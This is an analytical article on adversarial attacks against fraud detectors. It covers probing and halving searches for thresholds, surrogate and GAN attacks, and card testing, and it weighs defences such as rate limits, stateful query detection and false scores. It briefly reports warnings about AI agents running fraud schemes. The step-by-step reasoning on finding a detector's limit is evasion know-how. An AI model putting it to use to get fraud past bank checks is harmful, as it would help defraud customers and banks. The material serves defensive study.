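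*Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier simulation that included the fraudster's costs and earnings and a changing detector. The simulated fraudster pays $50 for each stolen card, then repeatedly chooses between a small payment, which earns $5 if it passes, and a large one, which earns $50. The fraudster can't use a card again after a refusal, and the detector always refuses a card's sixth payment. The maximum profit per card is therefore 5 × $50 − $50 = $200.

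The fraudster's program tracks the average result of each choice in each situation, defined by the number of small and large payments already made on the card. It updates these averages after each card and favors the choice with the higher average. With at most five accepted payments per card, the choice matters in 15 situations. There are two choices in each, so the program has only 30 averages to learn. Mead and colleagues found that 200 cards were enough to learn the best policy against a fixed detector.

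In another experiment, the detector's threshold changed at random while the fraudster was learning, so what the fraudster learned under one threshold was often wrong under the next. When the threshold changed every 64 cards, the fraudster captured a smaller share of the possible profit than against a fixed threshold. Changing it every 32 and every 16 cards reduced the share further, but more frequent changes made little additional difference.

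This is useful evidence that a success may not last, but the simulation is very small. The detector was a logistic regression with three inputs, and it separated fraud from genuine payments only moderately well (an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). Mead and colleagues built it from real card data from a large financial institution, but their fraudster could choose between only two sizes of payment. With more choices, the number of cards needed to learn would rise. The intervals are also measured in the attacker's cards, not days, so a bank that wanted to change its threshold every 16 cards would need to know how fast the attacker was using them.

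### Insurance claims generated from noise

*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) makes the much bolder claim that an attacker who knows neither the training data nor the model's internals can get fraudulent claims accepted 99% of the time. The method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which normally consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to produce artificial records and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

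In Pang and Li's attack, a generator turns random noise into a claim, which a surrogate model then classifies. The generator receives a reward when the surrogate gives the intended answer, and training continues until the surrogate almost always does. Pang and Li tested the trained generator on XGBoost and on an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, and report a 99% success rate for both.

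The experiment doesn't establish what the attacker needs, because the paper doesn't report what data the surrogate was trained on or how many of the target's responses the attack used. If the surrogate was trained on the detector's own training records, the attacker had access to that data. If the "surrogate" was the target itself, as one passage in the method allows, the attacker needed no data but made an unknown number of probes. The two cases have opposite implications for the claim about training sets.

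The data also differ from what the title suggests and appear to concern car insurance. The public dataset has 1,000 records and 38 features, and the most influential features include incident severity, the vehicle claim and the umbrella policy limit. *Investigation into Vehicle Insurance Claims Fraud*, which analyzes a public file of car insurance claims, shows the same field names.

More seriously, the experiment doesn't ensure that the generated records are usable as claims. The abstract describes subtly modifying real records, but the method starts from noise, and Pang and Li report no check that the output is valid. A generated claim might have a total that doesn't equal the sum of its parts, or a policy that began after the accident. The detectors were also weak. Random noise, kept whenever it lowered a model's accuracy, cut XGBoost's accuracy from 81.4% to 7%. The 99% result shows that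 a generator can find inputs a small model classifies as genuine, but not that an insurer would pay those claims.

### Reconstructing strategies from real payments

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) study what fraudsters have actually done, using data from Ant International, a large payment company. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The researchers argue that a reward written in advance, as in FRAUD-RLA, may not match what real fraudsters prefer.

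The model represents each payment as a choice of card, device, amount, waiting time and other details, and each choice can depend on all earlier payments and their outcomes. This removes one of FRAUD-RLA's simplifications, because a refusal changes the situation for the next attempt. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the fraudster's behaviour. One feature is 1 if the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device after a refusal for risk, and 0 otherwise. Training raises the weights of features that are more common in the real fraud sequences than in the generated ones, then adjusts the generated sequences to the new weights.

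The study doesn't test an attacker who starts without data. Its dataset covers about 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments, and a model adapted from the company's own risk system provides feedback on the generated payments. He et al. built the method for the defender, who uses the generated frauds as extra training examples.

Its real sequences are the part that bears on the claim. In one, somebody tried several cards in quick succession at a fixed amount, was repeatedly refused, and then kept trying at a lower fixed amount. That resembles the manual search Zoldi described, though trying many cards at one amount may test the cards more than the detector. He and colleagues turned the pattern into a rule and applied it to a validation set. It matched 3.95% of the sequences that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment, so the pattern was about 16 times as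 common in fraud but absent from 96% of the fraudulent sequences. Some of those may involve slower probing, or probing spread over several user accounts, which a rule about one user's payments would miss.

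## What probing costs in practice and whether criminals do it

Some of the fraudsters in the Ant International data kept trying after several refusals, so they were able to make at least a few probes. But the third premise of the argument requires that an attacker can make enough probes to learn something worth more than the probes cost. That cost varies a great deal. A criminal loses very little when ten identity photos are rejected, but may lose ten hijacked bank accounts when ten transfers are refused.

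### The price of an answer

If a refused payment gets the card blocked, the attacker has to buy another. Mead and colleagues priced a stolen card at $50 in their simulation. At that price, the 255 refusals in FRAUD-RLA's first 300 attempts against a random forest would cost $12,750, and the 45 accepted payments would have to bring in about $283 each to cover that. Lunghi and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that automatic checks limit how often anyone can use a card and block it when payments come too fast, so the attacker can't avoid this cost by making many quick payments on each card.

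A payment refused for reasons unrelated to fraud can mislead the attacker. Suppose one in ten payments that the detector would accept fails for another reason, such as an empty account. In the halving search on fresh accounts, seven of the ten probes should pass, and the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A false refusal makes the attacker underestimate the limit. If it happens at €256, the search ends just below €256, about half the real limit. The attacker can reduce this risk by retrying every refused amount on a second account. That raises the chance of a correct result to 0.99⁷, or about 93%, but increases the average number of probes from 10 to about 14.

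Repeated probing helps an attacker less when several controls can each cause a refusal. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook filters spam. The first layer looks for automation and stops attackers who send repeated queries in a short time. The next two check how the account got permission to post and whether it behaves like a normal user. Only the last layer examines the post's content, which is the only part most research papers consider. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may also respond by banning the user, removing the post, asking for a CAPTCHA or waiting before it acts, and the same post can get different responses at different times. A bank's response is clearer, at least about whether the payment went through.

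Delayed results make the attacker's search either slower or less precise. If investigators may still stop a payment the next day, and the attacker waits a day for each result, ten halving probes take ten days. The attacker could instead send ten payments at once from ten accounts, but then no result can guide the next probe, so the best plan is to space the amounts evenly, about €93 apart. The toy detector accepts the five payments up to €465 and refuses the five from €559, so the attacker knows the limit to within €93 instead of €1.

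A slow search also leaves an attacker less time to use the result. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that every attack takes time to construct and loses its value when the model changes. They regard even quarterly retraining as a significant barrier. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes a similar argument about software that detects network intruders, especially when its models keep changing. If a bank retrains monthly, an attacker who starts a ten-day search on the day of retraining has about 20 days left to profit from it.

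Probes also leave records. If all ten victims' accounts in the search on fresh accounts paid the same receiving account, a complaint from one customer would lead the bank to the other nine payments. Using a different receiving account for each probe breaks that link but requires nine more accounts.

### A limit that moves during the search

As the earlier halving example showed, an attacker who sends all ten probes from one account within an hour lowers the toy detector's limit by €50 with each attempt. Before probe number k the limit is

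500 − 50 × (k − 1) euros

| Probe | Amount | Limit at that moment | Answer | Answer on a fresh account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €512 | €500 | blocked | blocked |
| 2 | €256 | €450 | accepted | accepted |
| 3 | €384 | €400 | accepted | accepted |
| 4 | €448 | €350 | blocked | accepted |
| 5 | €416 | €300 | blocked | accepted |
| 6 | €400 | €250 | blocked | accepted |
| 7 | €392 | €200 | blocked | accepted |
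| 8 | €388 | €150 | blocked | accepted |
| 9 | €386 | €100 | blocked | accepted |
| 10 | €385 | €50 | blocked | accepted |

The last seven refusals are all misleading. After the fourth probe the attacker lowers the amount by €32, then €16, then less, while the limit falls by €50 each time, so the amount stays above the limit and the search ends at about €384. The detector then blocks every further payment from that account to a new payee until the earlier attempts start to drop out of the hourly count.

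The attempt count makes the search less profitable. The two accepted probes bring in €640, compared with €3,061 for the same search on ten fresh accounts. But it doesn't stop the attack, because a payment of €384 on a fresh account scores 6.84 and passes. An attacker with 100 fresh accounts would take €38,400, which is 23% less than the €49,900 that payments of €499 would bring.

The wrong answer has an advantage on an account where the customer has just made two payments, because €384 still passes there and €499 doesn't. The attacker can't see those payments, so they need some margin anyway, and the faulty search happens to provide it.

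An attacker can also wait slightly more than an hour between probes, which keeps the count at zero, and the search then finds €499 in a little over nine hours. If each refusal also stops the account, that search uses up three accounts and ends on a fourth. Trying rising amounts would use up fewer accounts: €100, €200, €300 and €400 pass, €500 fails, and the attacker knows the limit to within €100 after losing one account. The most precise search does not necessarily use up the fewest accounts, which is a reason to be careful with the query counts that researchers report.

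### Cheap probes and expensive ones

How much the attacker loses with a refusal depends on what the attempt was for.

| Probe | What a refusal costs | What an acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check or account application | A forged document or an invented identity | That this identity can open an account |
| Small card payment | A card number, possibly a guessed one | That the card works and a small amount passes |
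| Large transfer | Access to a victim's account | That this amount passes from this account |

Probing is probably cheapest at identity checks. In an issue of its bulletin Cornerstone that cites data from early 2025, the US law enforcement agency Homeland Security Investigations reports that fraudsters submit slightly different synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details, and learn from the results how to avoid detection. Its main example is a technique called "repeaters", in which criminals vary the facial features or the background in an identity image until a version passes, then use that identity, with further small variations, on many platforms.

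Reusing a version that passes further reduces the number of attempts needed per company. If a criminal needs 200 attempts to find one and then uses it against 100 companies, that averages two attempts per company. HSI reports that many fraud organisations now perfect one fake identity and then use it in automated attacks on hundreds or thousands of businesses. The security experts it cites say that traditional checks fail because "they treat each verification as an isolated event."

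The materials also seem easy to get. HSI reports, citing the identity verification company iProov, that a group based in Latin America had collected identity documents and matching face images from people who sold their own. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), citing the security company Group-IB, mentions dark-web markets that sell "synthetic identity kits" with AI-generated video avatars and cloned voices at affordable prices.

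In card testing, criminals make small payments to find out which of the card numbers they hold still work. In a BIN attack, they start with only the bank identification number (BIN), the first part of a card number, which identifies the issuer, and guess the rest by trial and error. A wrong guess costs them almost nothing because they never paid for that number.

These are probes, but they mostly answer a different question from the one in the halving search. A card tester wants to know whether a card is live. The toy detector, for example, accepts €1 to a new payee if the account has made fewer than ten attempts in the last hour, and that acceptance reveals almost nothing about whether €499 would pass. An attacker can find out cheaply how a bank treats small payments or new applicants, but the results don't show how it treats large transfers, which are worth the most to the attacker.

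Large transfers are the hardest to probe because each probe needs access to an account with money in it. An attacker with that access may have better uses for it than probing. Maritz, a product manager at the authentication company Entersekt, says in Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them* that criminals sometimes control an account for weeks or months before they move any money. During that time they could read the customer's payment history, which the black-box attacker of Carminati and colleagues needs and which is hard to get by probing. HSI warns that a disgruntled employee could also tell criminals what triggers an alert. One such conversation might teach them as much as thousands of probes.

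### Free probes still take work

A 2021 contest gives some idea of what people can do when a refusal has no consequences. Contestants received ten phishing webpages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords, and had to edit the pages' code so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. Each detector returned a probability of phishing, so the contestants had score feedback. They could submit as often as they liked, but ties went to the team with the fewest queries.

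Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission records from the organisers:

| Place | Queries | Time from the start of the contest to the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| 2nd | 343 | not reported |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | not reported |

The winners used 32 queries per page, without the detectors' training data. They had planned to copy the detectors, but dropped the idea when they saw a rival succeed with a few hundred queries, because copying would have taken too many. Instead, they relied on their knowledge of how webpages work. This is good evidence that expertise and a modest number of probes can replace a training set, at least where the attacker sees scores and controls nearly the whole input, much more of it than someone paying with a stolen card does.

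Query counts are a poor guide to effort. The team in fourth place used 31 times as many queries as the winners, but Apruzzese and colleagues think the team automated its queries and probably spent little human time on them. The winners' figure of 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the person in third place, is an upper limit because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. The automated method may well be the cheapest of the four for a criminal whose probes are free, but it would be by far the most expensive for one who loses a card with each refusal.

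### How good the field evidence is

The best direct evidence of probing in payments is still the Ant International sequence that He and colleagues describe, because it comes from transaction records and shows someone reacting to refusals. That person may, however, have been testing the cards rather than the detector.

HSI is a government agency, but most of the evidence in its bulletin comes from companies that sell fraud protection. The account of repeaters comes from AU10TIX, which sells identity verification, as reported by the news site TechRadar. The bulletin also cites Sumsub, which sells similar checks and recorded a rise of more than 300% in synthetic identity document fraud on its own platform in North America between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. A rise in the forgeries a company detects can mean more forgeries or better detection, and it doesn't show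 how many attempts a criminal needed before one succeeded. HSI also states that payment fraudsters change the timing and amount of transactions to learn how to avoid detection, but it describes no case.

Maritz gives the most specific description of probing a bank. He says bots test a bank's login or transaction controls and use the responses, such as a successful login or a flagged payment, to find the weakest defences. They then keep adjusting signals such as the timing of actions or the device fingerprint (the technical details a bank uses to recognise a phone or computer). He also reports "significant growth" in BIN attacks at Entersekt, but gives no figure. Entersekt sells authentication to banks and presumably sees many real attacks, but a reader can't check how many, or whether the bots adapt on their own or follow a script that someone updates.

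INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has broader sources, including reports from its member countries. It rates the global risk from financial fraud as high and cites an estimate of $442 billion in losses for 2025, published by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the fraud detection company Feedzai. Little of this evidence concerns probing. Member countries most often reported business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive and persuade an employee to transfer money. The bank's detector still evaluates the transfer, and the new payee may raise its fraud score. But the customer's employee makes the transfer with the right login and probably from the usual device, so many of the features the detector checks look normal without the criminal having to discover how to imitate them.

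In one case in the assessment, criminals in South America got around banks' controls without studying their fraud models. They used stolen personal data to move victims' phone numbers to lines they controlled, which let them intercept the codes that the banks sent. They then changed the delivery addresses and ordered new credit cards in the victims' names. To get past fingerprint checks, a technician forged fingerprints with laser equipment. This took skill, money and several people with separate jobs, so a lack of resources can't explain why they attacked the authentication instead of the fraud model, though the authentication may have been easier to defeat.

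### Whether anyone trains a model to do it

Probing includes both changing an amount by hand and running a script that tries thousands of variations. Neither requires the surrogate models, gradient estimates or reinforcement learning used in research papers. The dispute over real-world use is mainly about whether criminals have any reason to use the research methods.

Apruzzese and colleagues, including researchers at Meta and Norton, think criminals mostly don't probe detectors. Their paper's title draws on a remark that people from industry kept making at a 2022 seminar: "Real attackers guess." They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are weak evidence about fraud in particular, because a bank has little reason to publish that someone got past its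 detector, and it may not know.

Their second piece of evidence is better. In July 2022 a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers, analysed hundreds of thousands of webpages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. These 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one at a time. For example, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped it or other parts of the image, and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades.

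However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who optimised a page until the detector was confident that it was harmless would have succeeded without appearing in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the use of gradients, because an optimised page and a lucky guess can look alike. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

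The paper's economic argument doesn't depend on the sample. An attacker chooses the cheapest method that works, and if blurring a logo works, nobody needs to train a surrogate. The paper quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable common mark, rather than optimising an adversarial example. By the same reasoning, criminals should change their methods if the simple ones stop working, so the absence of sophisticated attacks today may partly reflect how well the simple ones still work.

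Later papers have repeated the sceptical view more often than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese as saying that no concrete evidence shows a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders have no intended way to query such a detector. That reason doesn't apply to payments, because anyone who submits a payment gets an answer.

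The slogan about gradients also rules out fewer attacks than it seems to. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best version and repeats. This attacker searches systematically without computing gradients, as do the Boundary Attack and the halving search. Criminals could therefore be probing fraud detectors quite effectively even if the sceptics are right that they don't compute gradients.

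Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from the research organisation MITRE's public list. They found that many involved no malicious attacker, or an attacker who could have reached the same goal more easily. The case closest to surrogate attacks on fraud detectors involved Proofpoint's spam filter. Security researchers used information that the filter added to emails to build a copycat model, then used what they learned from the copy to evade the filter. The method therefore worked against a commercial product outside the laboratory, but the people who used it were not criminals.

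None of these accounts documents a criminal group that trained a model on a fraud detector's answers and used it to steal money. FICO says such attacks already happen, but doesn't describe one. Raff and colleagues still rate black-box evasion as realistic, though unlikely for the average company. They base this rating on their own judgement, and note that a fraud model is a more likely target than a model a company uses internally, because it deals with outsiders.

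### Whether AI agents will make probing cheap

Warnings in 2026 have shifted from attackers who train models to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. INTERPOL writes that agents can now plan and execute entire fraud schemes, and the steps it lists include researching victims, harvesting logins, breaking into systems and calculating a ransom. Those steps come from an August 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic. They describe extortion with stolen data and don't include testing a bank's fraud detector.

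INTERPOL's (2026) press release for the assessment states as a finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The assessment itself gives this as an estimate, taken from a report on cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency. Such scams work by deceiving people, so the figure relates to persuasion and does not show how well AI evades a detector.

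Companies that sell defences cite INTERPOL in turn. *The war arrived on schedule*, a blog post by the fraud detection vendor BioCatch, presents INTERPOL's assessment as confirmation of a warning about agents that its author had published in April 2025. These companies see attacks that academics don't, and their warnings may be right despite their commercial interest. But when a vendor cites a police report that itself relies on companies, the number of warnings is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Maritz's claim that bots improve with each interaction is the one most worth measuring, but he doesn't report how many attempts they need or how often they get through.

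The likely effect of agents depends on which cost they reduce. In the phishing contest the main cost was skilled human time, so an agent that could do the same work would make such attacks much cheaper. The same applies to identity checks, since generating another face or document takes little more than computing. In payments, labour is only part of the cost. An agent doesn't make a hijacked account easier to replace or get an investigator's verdict sooner. Speed can even be a disadvantage, because an agent that sent ten probes from one account to the toy detector within a minute would end up at €384, while a person who waited an hour between attempts would find €499.

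## Limiting what probes reveal and detecting them

The toy detector counts recent attempts because a burst of payments is suspicious, but the count also causes an attacker who searches quickly to find the wrong limit. A bank can deliberately interfere with probing, without making its model any better at recognising fraud. It can tell the attacker less, allow fewer attempts, look for attempts that belong to a search, return false answers, or keep changing the detector. Each measure also affects honest customers, who send nearly all payments.

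### Telling the attacker less

Someone paying by card or transfer already sees only the decision, so hiding scores matters mainly for merchants' connections and banks' test systems, where criminals could obtain scores in Zoldi's account. The best measure of the benefit comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression from its scores and 827 to copy it from decisions. Hiding the score meant the attack took about 20 times as many queries, but it still worked. Hiding scores also prevents honest merchants from using them to choose which orders to check by hand, and it doesn't help if the model is stolen. FICO warns that even an encrypted copy may still return results for test transactions, and the thief could then send as many as they liked.

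Rounding the score is a milder version. Suppose a merchant sees the toy detector's score rounded down to a whole number. First payments of €410 and €490 to a new payee both score 7, so changing the amount within that range reveals nothing. But the rounded score rises from 6 to 7 at €400 and from 7 to 8 at €500, and a halving search can find each of these amounts in about ten probes. The attacker then knows that €100 adds one point, which two probes would have shown with exact scores.

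Decline messages can reveal more than scores do. If the bank replies "amount too high for a new payee", the attacker learns from one refusal which inputs matter. If it replies that €499 would have gone through, the attacker doesn't need the halving search at all. If the bank uses a plain "declined" for fraud, an empty account and a technical fault, the attacker has to repeat refused probes, which in the earlier example raised the average search from 10 probes to about 14. A plain "declined" also leaves an honest customer unsure whether to add money, call the bank or try another card.

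Delaying the answer slows a search, as the ten-day example showed, but the delay can reveal information about the score. Suppose the bank holds payments that score between 7 and 8 for review and decides the rest at once. A first payment to a new payee then waits only if the amount is between €400 and €500, so an attacker can use the wait as a rough score. Holding every payment would avoid this but make every customer wait. Banks have little room to delay instant euro transfers, because EU Regulation 2024/886 gives them ten seconds to complete one.

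### What a bank has to explain

EU law sets a minimum for what a bank must tell a customer when it refuses a payment or blocks a card. Article 79 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires a provider that refuses a payment order to notify the customer. If possible, the notice must include the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal, unless other law forbids it. Under Article 68, a provider that blocks a card or another payment instrument must also give its reasons, but may withhold them if giving them would compromise "objectively justified security reasons". Neither article requires the bank to disclose a score or a threshold, so it can say it suspects fraud without describing what raised the suspicion.

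In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected credit applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. This duty generally doesn't apply when a card payment is declined at the point of sale. Loan applications are easier to probe than card payments because the applicant fills in more of the record, as the tests on German Credit and Lending Club data showed, and learns more from a refusal.

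The bank owes these duties to the customer, who may not be the person attempting the payment. It can show only "declined" where the payment was attempted and explain the refusal through the customer's registered phone or at a branch. This keeps the explanation from a thief who has only the card number, with little inconvenience to the customer or compromise of the bank's legal duties. It fails when the thief has also taken over the customer's phone number, as the South American group in INTERPOL's assessment did.

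### Limits on the number of attempts

A rate limit caps the attempts from one card, device, merchant or network in a given period. If a bank allows three attempts a day per card and ten per device, an attacker needs 100 cards and 30 devices to send 300 probes in one day. At the $50 per card that Mead and colleagues assumed, the cards cost $5,000. They cost almost nothing if the attacker guessed the card numbers, as in some card testing.

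A limit therefore works better the harder it is for an attacker to replace the identity it counts. Accounts that require a verified person are expensive to replace, while an email address costs almost nothing. Device limits lie somewhere between, and Maritz's report of bots that keep adjusting their device fingerprint suggests that some attackers can make one machine look like several. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed *Blacklight*, a defence for image classifiers, on the assumption that an attacker controls many accounts and internet addresses and moves to the next when one is banned. They cite measurements showing that such fake accounts are common in online attacks.

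Limits on shared identities catch attackers who change cards, but they also catch more honest customers. Many people may use one network address, and a busy shop may send 1,000 payments an hour. If an attacker adds 300 probes there, the total rises by 30%, which could also happen on an ordinary Saturday. Counting refusals works better because probing can change that number much more. In *FRAUD-RLA*, a random forest refused 255 of the learning program's first 300 attempts. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 payments normally fail, that would raise its refusals from 20 to 275. The neural network refused only 84, so a detector that is easier to evade also produces fewer warnings of probing.

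In the FICO patent, Zoldi and Liu propose this kind of monitoring. They suggest counting transactions by minute, hour and day, and looking for unusual volumes from one postal code, internet address or payment switch. They add an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and restore ordinary transactions. It restores unfamiliar combinations of transaction details badly, so a large error suggests that someone invented the transaction. The patent gives no detection rate for either method. The autoencoder would probably work better against crude test data than against transactions that mimic ordinary ones.

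### Recognising a search by its probes

Counting attempts ignores what is in them. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones and looks for the near-repeats that a search produces. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the idea for image classifiers. Their scheme works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each submitted image into 256 numbers, chosen so that images that look alike get similar numbers.
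2. The service stores these numbers for each user.
3. For every new image, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier images from that user.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears the stored history.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that their scheme would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but only after many detections. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while a version of NES that uses only decisions needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so the number of detections is the number of accounts an attack uses up. The most effective attack they could devise against their own scheme still triggered 97 detections per success.

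They also estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection altogether from a single account. If the service keeps each query for 100 hours, an attacker who would otherwise trigger 97 detections would need 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries and charges $1.50 per thousand, the attack costs about $1,500 instead of $20. These estimates assume that the attacker knows exactly which query would trigger a detection, so a real attacker might need more time or money.

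Both standard attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries. The scheme can't detect an attack sooner because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. It would miss a halving search that uses ten probes, and it would miss the winners of the phishing contest, who used 32 queries per page. Comparing fewer queries would allow earlier detection, but the threshold would have to be stricter to keep false alarms at 0.1%.

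*Blacklight* detects attacks much faster and doesn't depend on accounts. It cuts each image into many overlapping pieces, computes a hash of each piece (a short code that hides the content), and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. It flags an image that shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier image. Li and colleagues tested it against five attacks on four image classifiers, and it detected every attack before it succeeded. The first detection came after an average of two to seven queries for four of the attacks and 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

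The response to a detection mattered as much as the detection. Li and colleagues rejected flagged queries rather than banning accounts, because a ban severely punishes a wrongly suspected customer but does little to an attacker with spare accounts. No attack then succeeded within 100,000 queries. When they tested Chen and colleagues' earlier scheme on the same task, it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, so between 78% and 100% of persistent attackers still succeeded.

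### Payments that look alike

Chen et al. and Li et al. tested only images and left other kinds of data to future work. Two unrelated photographs almost never match closely, so a near-repeat is good evidence of an attack. It is weaker evidence among payments, because legitimate payments often repeat. Thousands of customers pay the same subscription on the same day, and a parent may send €50 to each of three children within a minute.

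A test with deliberately repetitive images gives some idea of the problem. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, built 100 sequences of each of four types, with 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each scheme flagged on the small CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
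|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With default settings, Blacklight flagged 66% of the harmless sequences. Two of the three harmless types consisted of near-repeats, so this rate shouldn't be expected in everyday use. But a bank's payments may well resemble the near-repeating camera stills more than the unrelated pictures. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed almost half of the attacks.

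Lee and colleagues avoid this choice by adding a second check. Once their method finds a group of similar queries, it tests whether the model's scores depend on one another over time. Scores from an attacker's search do, because the attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, while scores for camera stills vary without such a pattern. A bank could run this check even if customers never see a score. In a harder test, with 50 attack queries mixed into thousands of harmless ones, the method's false-positive rate averaged 6% on larger photographs, compared with 42% for the default Blacklight.

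However, payment scores may depend on one another even without probing. Suppose a customer makes five payments of €100 to a known payee within an hour. The toy detector scores them at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, because each attempt adds half a point to the next score. The scores rise as steadily as in a search, although the payments are legitimate. The method also needs at least 15 similar queries, and a halving search ends before then.

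Banks process so many payments that even a low false-alarm rate would flag many honest ones. At a million payments a day, a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms, ten times the number of frauds at the Irish rate. Reviewing them would take up a tenth of the review capacity in the earlier example. If the bank refused those payments automatically, as Blacklight does with image queries, it would turn away 1,000 honest customers a day, even if no one was probing the detector.

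*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) and Lee and colleagues both report that attackers who know about such schemes and adapt to them have defeated several. Some attacks also don't need the similar probes that the schemes look for. The black-box attacker of Carminati and colleagues prepares payments on a surrogate and never probes. An attacker who will accept any success can try unrelated inputs. Chen and colleagues calculate that someone who wants any misclassified image, instead of a particular one, should find one after about 13 random tries against a classifier with 92% accuracy. A thief can often accept any payment that gets past the detector, although it also has to be profitable.

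Stateful detection probably suits identity checks better than payments. The "repeaters" in the US Homeland Security bulletin submit the same face with small variations, which is very close to what Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested. The repeaters are also reused across many companies, so a shared database of fingerprints would find more of them than any one company could.

### False scores

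A defender who suspects probing can return false scores. The basic method in Zoldi and Liu's patent does this without changing any of the bank's decisions. If the threshold is 950, the system picks N transactions at random from those scoring 940 to 949 and swaps their scores with those of N transactions scoring 0 to 9. It then does the same for 930 to 939 and 10 to 19, and so on towards the middle. The number of transactions in each band stays the same, and no score at or above 950 changes. A model trained on these scores will treat some very suspicious payments as harmless and some harmless ones as very suspicious.

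They then repeated their test of frauds that the copy of Falcon scored just below the threshold. In the table, N is given as a share of the transactions that originally scored 940 to 949:

| Transactions exchanged per band | Selected frauds that Falcon let through | By value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Half | 71% | 66% |
| All | 65% | 60% |

The most thorough version cut the attacker's success rate by 11 percentage points, but almost two thirds of the selected frauds still got through. The attacker in this experiment had unusually good data, so the defence might work better against one with worse data. The patent reports no tests of that, or of an attacker who knows that some scores are false.

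Exchanging scores below the threshold harms no customer as long as nobody uses those scores. But if the bank asks for an extra security code at scores of 700 and above, the exchange would put some harmless payments through that check and let some suspicious ones skip it. When an adversary is detected, the patented method exchanges scores across the threshold or shuffles them over the whole range. If the detection is wrong, a genuine payment can receive a fraud score and a fraud can receive a harmless one. Zoldi and Liu suggest sending codes that mark the output as one the bank should ignore, but this protects customers only if the codes reach every system that acts on the score.

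FICO also describes using false scores as bait. The detector might give unusually low scores to a suspected attacker's test purchases between $300 and $500. The bank would then watch for a wave of real purchases in that range and trace where they come from. FICO gives no results, and the bank would have to recognise the returning attacker among all the customers who spend similar amounts. Li and colleagues considered misleading answers for Blacklight and rejected them, partly because they require computing and record-keeping and partly because a defender might accidentally give an attacker a correct answer.

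Newer research on images tries to make false scores harder for attackers to detect. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) first tested the strongest earlier method of this type. A model protected by that method classified 61.7% of images correctly under an ordinary attack, but only 41.5% when the attacker adapted to the defence. The paper's own method makes the reported score jump up and down as the true score changes, so a lower reported score can mean that the attack is either closer to success or further from it. This method protected models better in the paper's tests, including against attackers who knew about it.

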